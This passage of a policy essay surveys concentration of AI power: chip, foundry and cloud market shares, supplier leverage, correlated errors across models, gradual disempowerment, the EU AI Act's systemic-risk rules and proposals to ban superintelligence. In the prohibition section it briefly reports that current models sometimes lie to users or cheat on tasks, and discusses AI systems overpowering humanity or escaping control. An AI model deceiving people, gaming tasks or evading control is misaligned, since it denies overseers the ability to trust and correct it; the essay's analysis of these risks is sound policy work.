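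NVIDIA has less power over its largest customers than this share suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around five million NVIDIA H100 chips, and Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost four million of that total. Google can therefore largely do without NVIDIA, while a university or small company has no chips of its own to use instead.

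Most chip designers, including NVIDIA, own no factories and pay contract manufacturers, or foundries, to make their chips. TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover simple chips as well as advanced ones, so they can't confirm or refute the 90% figure.

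The 90% figure may come from a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group. According to Tom's Hardware, the study put 92% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres (smaller numbers denote newer generations) in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. The 92% covers all of Taiwan, not just TSMC. Later figures from the association, also reported by Tom's Hardware, put Taiwan's share of production of such logic chips at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%.

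TSMC may still make 90% of the chips in some newer generation, but it has competitors there too. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung brought out 2-nanometre devices in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. One was a laptop processor and the other a phone chip, so they do not prove that NVIDIA could move its orders. New factories will also reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan. I-Connect007's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* reports a projection that the United States will have 28% of advanced logic capacity by 2032, up from none in 2022. But some of the new American plants belong to TSMC, so they will not reduce dependence on the company.

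The figure for data centres, which gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google over two-thirds, seems to mix ownership of AI compute with spending on cloud services. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The company-level estimates imply that the first three owned about 55%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the same three took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure, but this includes ordinary computing such as websites and payroll databases.

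A ministry that keeps its records in the cloud depends on the three cloud companies whether or not it uses AI. The owners of AI compute also have leverage over AI laboratories, since OpenAI and Anthropic obtain almost all of their compute from cloud providers. Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading American owners. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

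A single market-share figure for models is not very informative, because some developers sell subscriptions, others charge by the amount of text or include a model in another product, and nobody can count how often people run open-weight models on their own machines. Epoch AI identifies five laboratories at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Applications are sold in separate markets, so a company may dominate software for law courts and sell nothing to hospitals. Many application makers rent their models from a laboratory that also sells competing products.

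### Why it is hard to enter

Advanced chips and models both require enormous spending before the first sale, which favours companies that already have many customers. If training a model costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a newcomer with five million has to recover $200. The real sums are larger. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In chip manufacturing, the cost has driven out experienced firms as well as newcomers. The Hoover Institution notes that two major foundries, UMC and GlobalFoundries, chose not to invest in competing at the leading edge.

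TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7% in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), meaning that about two-thirds of its revenue was left after the direct costs of production. High profits normally attract competitors, so a manufacturer can seldom keep a margin like that unless rivals find it very hard to copy what it does.

A newcomer with a better chip design may also be unable to get it made. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA had secured more than 60% of TSMC's 2025 and 2026 capacity for CoWoS, a process that joins processors to fast memory. This barrier may be temporary. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 35,000 wafers a month in late 2024 to about 80,000 a year later, and was aiming for 130,000 by the end of 2026.

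Large companies can use their position in one layer of AI infrastructure to gain an advantage in another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft have moved into AI by building cloud infrastructure, developing open-source software and investing in start-ups. A start-up may therefore compete with a company that also invests in it and provides its cloud computing.

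New companies still enter the cloud market, however. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue in two years. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud infrastructure providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. These newcomers make the cloud market more competitive, but they also need advanced chips, so they don't weaken TSMC's position.

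### What dependence is worth to a supplier

Suppose a tax agency uses one company's AI to process returns. An equally good alternative costs $10 million a year, but switching would cost a further $30 million once, to rewrite software, retrain staff and check the results. If the agency plans three years ahead, leaving would cost $60 million in total, or $20 million a year. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $20 million a year, twice the price of the alternative, before the agency would save money by leaving.

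In general, the highest price is *a* + *s*/*n*, where *a* is the annual price of the alternative, *s* is the cost of switching and *n* is the number of years over which the customer spreads that cost. Open-weight models and portability (the ability to move data and software to another supplier without rebuilding them) can change all three terms. The reductions in this table are invented to illustrate the size of the effect.

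| Situation | Alternative, per year | Switching cost, once | Years | Highest price, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10m | $30m | 3 | $20m |
| Open-weight model makes the alternative cheaper | $6m | $30m | 3 | $16m |
| Portability makes switching cheaper | $10m | $6m | 3 | $12m |
| Both | $6m | $6m | 3 | $8m |
| Both, with a longer plan | $6m | $6m | 6 | $7m |

An open-weight model lowers *a* because many companies can host the same model and compete on price. It can also lengthen *n*, since an agency with its own copy knows that nobody can withdraw it. But it may increase *s* if the agency has to buy hardware and hire engineers to run it. Portability mainly affects *s*, and in this example it has a larger effect than the cheaper model.

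A supplier can use its advantage to demand concessions instead of a higher price. If it charged only $12 million at the starting point, the agency would still lose $8 million a year by leaving. The agency might therefore accept conditions almost as bad for it as that loss, such as handing over more data or dropping a complaint. A regulator who looked only at prices would miss this.

The threat of a sudden cut-off could be worth even more to the supplier. If the agency needed six months to replace the service and lost $15 million a month in the meantime, the interruption would cost it $90 million on top of the cost of moving. The supplier would lose a customer and frighten others if it carried out the threat, so it would probably reserve it for major disputes. Portability offers little protection against a sudden cut-off unless the agency has already tested the replacement.

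There is some evidence that switching costs keep customers from leaving their cloud providers. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), an article on the work of the economist Cecilia Rikap, reports that most companies and states that tried to bypass Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind technologically. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that argues for a political position, and "most" is hard to verify. Still, customers would behave this way if *s* were large and the alternatives were worse.

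### When dependence spreads through an economy

The tax agency's problem becomes political when thousands of organisations share it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) offers a way to recognise this by describing AI as a cycle. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure determines who can build capable systems, and the expectation that those systems will make the economy more productive attracts more finance, whether or not they actually do so. Herrera calls a facility, platform or company that tightly connects these elements "regime-level AI infrastructure" and argues that regulators should assess the dependence it creates as well as its safety and accuracy.

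Herrera lists seven conditions:

1. It depends on large-scale investment.
2. It needs chips, data centres, energy and supply chains.
3. It produces or distributes AI capabilities instead of merely using them.
4. Organisations begin to depend on it.
5. Expected gains in productivity or similar benefits justify the investment.
6. It needs rules on matters such as access, standards and oversight.
7. It affects society, for example through working conditions or national autonomy.

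No single condition is sufficient, and there is no fixed threshold. The case for treating something as infrastructure gets stronger as it meets more of the conditions.

Herrera's leading example is the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, large computing centres for developing and running very large models. A gigafactory would meet several of the conditions before it was built. This helps a government that wants to act before dependence sets in, but the same conditions fit almost any big data centre, which is a weakness of the list. The fourth condition matters most, because a half-empty data centre gives its owner very little power, however much it cost. Herrera presents the framework as conceptual and has not tested it on data. A regulator who used it would still have to find out how many customers could leave, how quickly and at what price.

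The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, gives a broader account of how the dependence arose. In early 2024, Myers West wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build AI at scale. These firms have also influenced researchers' careers, the measures of prestige at leading conferences and ideas of what counts as progress. Myers West argues that their dominance drives the push towards larger systems, which increases demand for resources that only they can provide.

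The five largest owners' share of compute has risen since then, which is consistent with this argument but does not show that the companies created the demand. Larger models also worked better, so developers had a reason to build them regardless of who owned the data centres. The word "only" is less accurate now that CoreWeave and SpaceX rent out computing on a large scale. The argument about research holds up better. A supplier that influences which questions scientists pursue may affect which alternatives exist ten years later, and calculations of switching costs would not include that effect.

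### How far competition and governments limit the leverage

Customers have more choice among models than among chip factories. Cotra observes that the leading laboratories are only months apart and sell fairly interchangeable products. A dissatisfied customer can therefore usually find a substitute. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. Capable open-weight models push prices down further, because a laboratory that charges too much for an ordinary task will lose the work to a free model run on rented chips.

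This is strong evidence that no laboratory yet controls a utility, but weaker evidence about the future. Even if prices fall for a fixed level of ability, a developer can still charge a great deal for its best model, or price it low while customers build their systems around it. Competition among laboratories also does not help if power is concentrated among their suppliers, since even an open-weight model needs chips and a data centre. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Google, a competitor, and a failure or refusal by a common supplier could affect several rivals at once.

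Governments can also limit suppliers. NVIDIA dominated the Chinese market until American export controls restricted its sales there. According to Tom's Hardware, IDC put NVIDIA's share of Chinese AI chip shipments at 55%, down from a claimed 95% before the sanctions, with Huawei second at nearly 20%. Epoch AI, which measures computing power instead of counting cards, found that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as the leading source of new AI compute in China. A government can therefore take a large market away from the world's most successful chip designer. But a chokepoint can weaken over time, as China responded to the restrictions by buying more chips from its own companies.

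China is unusual in being able to do that. Herrera uses Spain and Chile as examples of countries that adopt AI actively but depend on foreign chips, clouds and advanced models. A Spanish ministry doesn't benefit from the American government's power over its American supplier, and it may have to worry about both. It could protect itself against one company by dividing its work among several, but the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are all American, and a single order from the American government could bind them all.

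## Systemic risks that nobody intends

A supplier that many organizations depend on can do serious harm by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Most of the machines were working again within days. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on the same few AI models, one fault could disrupt all of them in the same way.

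Gradual disempowerment, the slower loss of human influence as AI takes over people's work, could also happen without anyone wanting it.

### When everything fails at once

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to read scans, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, whether the hospitals use ten separate systems or one shared model. But the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20, if the failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if every failure comes from one shared cause.

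| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals failing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 |

The shared model causes trouble on fewer days, but the trouble is much worse. If one hospital fails, the other nine can take its patients, but if all ten fail, there is nowhere to send them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that expected losses add up the same way whether or not failures are related, but the chance of several severe losses at once can depend greatly on whether they are. It also distinguishes a common weakness, like the hospitals' shared model, from a failure that spreads from one service to another, as when a power cut stops water pumps.

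Even mostly separate systems can fail together more often than one might expect. If a shared cause, such as a common cloud provider, accounted for only a tenth of each hospital's risk, all ten hospitals would still fail together about one day in 1,000.

No single hospital has much reason to prevent this. Its own risk is 1% either way, so it makes sense to choose the shared model if that model is even slightly better than the alternatives. Researchers call widespread reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem. In 2021 they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

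### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying from several developers protects the hospitals only if the developers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they agreed 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

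Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A customer who compared their answers to catch mistakes would have missed almost all the errors they shared.

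Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and the same job description, the figure would be 75%. The simulation shows that an applicant rejected by one model is more likely to be rejected by another, so applying to many firms helps less than it would if the firms decided independently. It does not show that the models treated all the rejected applicants unfairly, since some were presumably unsuited to the job.

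The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any measurement of excess agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions they include. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracted 70% of errors and the other two 15% each, two unconnected models would give the same answer 53.5% of the time when both were wrong, not far below 60%.

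A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If half of the events happened and two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, because both errors are measured against the same outcomes. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike.

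The reason two models make the same mistake hardly matters to the hospitals, however. If a certain kind of scan misleads both models, a second supplier offers little protection against that error, and the hospital needs a different kind of check, such as a radiologist. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so greater variety is possible in principle. Ordinary training often doesn't produce such models unless developers aim for variety.

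### Institutions that no longer need people

Gradual disempowerment could be harder to reverse than a shared failure, which people usually notice and want to repair. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that markets, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because every society so far has had it.

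Their next premise is that AI could end the dependence. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A café sells coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI could take over nearly all cognitive tasks, leaving workers few others to move to. A firm that kept people in charge might make decisions too slowly to compete, so even managers who disliked the change would have a reason to accept it.

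People might still become richer in absolute terms, through welfare payments or investments. But as their share of total spending fell, businesses would have less reason to make what people wanted. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land and energy that AI businesses could use more profitably.

Culture has depended on people to adopt and repeat ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to material themselves, which would remove this limit. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic persona called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce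 it.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need encouraged rulers to build more responsive institutions. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

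That paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide their citizens with extensive services and many public jobs, but little say in politics. This arguably illustrates gradual disempowerment better, since people can lose influence while living comfortably. Norway is a counterexample because it remained a healthy democracy after it found oil, though it was already democratic by then and still needs its people to work.

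The argument's last step is that each loss makes the next harder to resist. A government could respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their income on a state that needed them less and less. They could demand more democracy to protect themselves, but a culture increasingly produced by AI could influence voters' opinions. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Nobody would have to plan this result, since it could come from everyone responding sensibly to their own situation.

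### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will still own capital when their labour is worthless. AI systems can invest it for them, and governments can tax any income the AI systems earn for themselves. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so economic power would probably become concentrated among a few humans.

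In a reply to Davidson, a co-author of the original argument says that ownership is less secure than it looks. Investors may fail to pick the companies that matter during rapid change, much as English landowners fell behind industrialists. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. Someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on if those are stolen, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

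The reply adds that people can keep formal control after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed. The objection is fair and suggests that owners would resist if they saw that they were losing control, though this is less reassuring for people who own nothing.

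Voting might protect people whose work is no longer needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The treatment of pensioners gives this argument some support, since many democracies treat them generously even though most neither work nor serve in the army. But pensioners vote in countries that still need workers, and those workers expect to retire one day. No democracy has yet had to respect the votes of a population whose work it did not need at all. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they think elected politicians may rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws that few people understand.

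AI could also make citizens more capable. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes Rosie, software that Brazilian activists have used to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge, but only about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

Page worries that a state could benefit more by using AI in place of a secret police. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near its end, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants.

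In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit responds to the idea of AI helpers by pointing out that companies and governments will have them too. Today, he notes, a person in a dispute with a large company can sometimes outwit it, because the company also has to rely on human brains. If both sides relied on AI, the company could pay for a stronger model and run it for longer. Its AI systems would also coordinate more easily than those of millions of citizens with different aims. Kulveit still thinks personal AI representatives would help somewhat, but he thinks people would also need a state designed to protect their influence.

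Davidson's strongest objection is that a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers if AI were reliably aligned. These leaders would also have good reason to stop a process that threatened them, and time to act because the process is gradual. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

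His critics answer that leaders often ignore good advice, and that some might accept losing control later in exchange for a century of wealth and power. This could happen, but only if many powerful people made the same bad choice. Gradual disempowerment is more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few kept it, without anyone plotting to concentrate power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario from a sociologist's point of view. He observes that all its feedback loops make matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people who expected to lose their jobs or influence would organise, and the conflict might change how governments adopted AI long before it could replace everyone. In one small example, Chinese officials forced the withdrawal of anti-corruption software.

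Jedlička is probably right that the path would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues describe. But if AI takes away the leverage of strikers and soldiers, opposition will be most effective early on, when the harm is still hard to see.

### From concentration to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even if AI concentrates power, this alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. In their view, anyone who predicts either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail. They also do not assume that spreading AI widely is safe.

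Sienicki and Sienicki describe gradual disempowerment as a sequence in which people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. Each step needs its own evidence. There is plenty of evidence that organisations are delegating work to AI, but much less that people are losing influence as a result. The claim that they will have no realistic way to regain it is still a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely the full sequence is.

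*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how specialists judge the danger. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

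Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24 risks by average severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies continued as they were, and an 11% chance if they made practical and affordable efforts to reduce the risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

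These results show that many people who study AI risks take concentrated power as seriously as weapons. They are better evidence of this than the survey of 22 European experts, but the exact rank means little because only 0.02 points separate first place from fourth. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% estimate runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. It reflects variation among the experts' answers, so it would not reveal an error that most of them shared. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

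The 18% covers more than extreme power concentration. The survey's category also included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality. Catastrophic harm included both authoritarian lock-in and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about a third of 1% of America's annual output. An expert could therefore give a high probability while expecting harm that society would recover from. The five-year horizon also makes the survey a poor guide to a process that might take decades. And since Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work, a high ranking is a reason to give the problem attention but not to favour a ban over other responses.

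### What EU law means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but it uses the term more narrowly than most researchers do. In the general sense, systemic risk comes from connections, so a mediocre model can create it if every hospital uses the same one. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

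The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says officials should adjust this threshold as technology changes and supplement it with tests of what models can do.

If all ten hospitals used one frontier model and it misread their scans, the definition could well apply. It would probably not apply if a cloud provider's power failure stopped the model, because that risk doesn't come from advanced capabilities. A small, specialised model would also fall outside the definition, however many hospitals used it. Other EU rules cover medical software, but under them products are mostly assessed one at a time.

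The definition is a poor fit for mistakes that several developers' models share. Each developer must assess its own model, and none can see how often its model's errors coincide with those of other developers' models in hospitals. Gradual disempowerment fits the definition even less well. It would affect "society as a whole", but it would result from thousands of organisations replacing people with many different systems, and no developer could prevent it by changing one model.

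The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks that developers who sign it must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concentration of power is not one of the four, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the AI Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. That flexibility might let the Commission interpret the term more broadly. Even then, its powers would apply mainly to the companies that make the models, and employers would still decide whether to replace clerks, radiologists or soldiers.

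## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

The EU's AI Act lets companies build models as powerful as they like, provided they assess and reduce the risks. Supporters of prohibition instead want governments to ban superintelligence, either permanently or until certain conditions hold. Most would still let people use today's models and develop specialised tools for medicine, science or driving.

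### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of a prohibition worry most that people could permanently lose control of a superintelligent system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that humanity could probably survive most harms from advanced AI, such as mass unemployment or new biological weapons, but might not survive AI systems able to overpower it. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. These estimates are opinions, since nobody has data on superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would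 kill far fewer people, so the argument would hold even if the true risk were 1%.

Supporters also argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in unfamiliar situations. Today's models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues infer that developers who cannot solve these problems are not ready for harder ones, where a failure might leave no second chance. This is good evidence that control is unsolved but not that it is impossible, so it makes a stronger case for a ban that can be lifted than for a permanent one.

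Competition discourages AI developers from slowing down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A developer that fears superintelligence may keep going because it expects somebody worse to build it otherwise. A ban that bound everyone would remove this reason to continue, and even some of the companies in the race might prefer it.

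A clear ban may also be harder to erode than a licensing system. A regulator with the power to approve advanced models would face pressure from companies that had already spent billions and from politicians afraid of falling behind, and both could cite each approval as a reason to grant the next. A rule that nobody may build superintelligence would leave less to negotiate. This advantage is only partial, because legislatures can repeal bans and somebody must still decide which systems a ban covers.

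The argument from concentrated power applies even if AI stays under human control. If developers learned to make superintelligence obedient, whoever commanded it might be able to overpower everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with few safeguards against permanent authoritarian rule. A prohibition would prevent this by stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

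Progress in controlling AI makes a takeover by AI less likely, but it also makes the technology more useful to a dictator. A ban that ended as soon as scientists could control superintelligence would therefore end when the danger from dictators was greatest. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments may also want to require progress against power concentration before they lift restrictions.

A ban on superintelligence would also address only part of the problem. A ruler could use AI well below superintelligence to replace officials and monitor opponents, and most proposed bans would still allow such systems. Enforcing a ban might itself give governments dangerous powers. The strongest argument for a ban is that it would prevent the overwhelming technological lead on which the most extreme scenarios depend.

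### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

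The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry also signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, so did researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

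The sentence attracted such a wide group partly because it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how to measure public support, or how governments would enforce the ban. People could sign it whether they expect a scientific consensus within three years or never. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

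The condition about public support matters most for concentrated power, because it would keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that a company could control its superintelligence. But "buy-in" is a weak safeguard if it means only a favourable opinion poll, since people might support the project without having any say over who commanded the superintelligence.

The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 64% is the relevant figure, and it is a clear majority. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people who did not support the status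 quo may want lighter changes or have no opinion.

Hardin's announcement gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, and wording could make a large difference. Few people would favour building something before scientists agree that it is safe. More might do so if the question mentioned possible cures for diseases or the chance that China would build it first. The poll shows that many Americans like the principle, but not that they would accept the drawbacks of enforcing it.

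### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators in several countries, has turned the principle into a political programme. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder Miotti (2026) argues that research on understanding AI is falling far behind research on making it more capable. He adds that even a brilliant solution to the control problem would not be enough without government intervention, because another company or country could ignore it and build an unsafe system. This is a good reason for binding rules, though a law requiring everyone to adopt the solution might work instead of a ban.

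Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs a large and visible industry. He points to the dominance of TSMC and NVIDIA, and to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti warns that governments may lose this advantage within a few years as algorithms and chips improve. In September 2026 he repeated his call for a ban in a *Time* article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), and urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

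Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then lead an international agreement, with export controls and sanctions against countries that try to build it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls this a "trust but verify" regime. Miotti compares it to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because several countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty and fear of retaliation probably helped to prevent their use. Miotti himself believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable, in which case building it would be a disaster even if nobody chose to use it.

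ControlAI has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Britain, which would make it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, with sentences of up to life in prison. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft rules out the defence that a developer meant to do good or followed a voluntary safety code.

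The draft also restricts steps that might lead to superintelligence. It would ban AI systems that carry out AI research with substantial autonomy, which would prevent an intelligence explosion in Britain. Developers would have to avoid significantly improving a model's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. This would affect ordinary products, since a model that becomes better at programming will usually become better at hacking too. The bill's main provisions would bind the Crown, so the British government could not exempt its own ministries or security services. That matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent anyone from ruling with superintelligence.

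### How an international ban could work

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty to show how governments could enforce a worldwide ban. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, and any Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency the technical body's director could tighten limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

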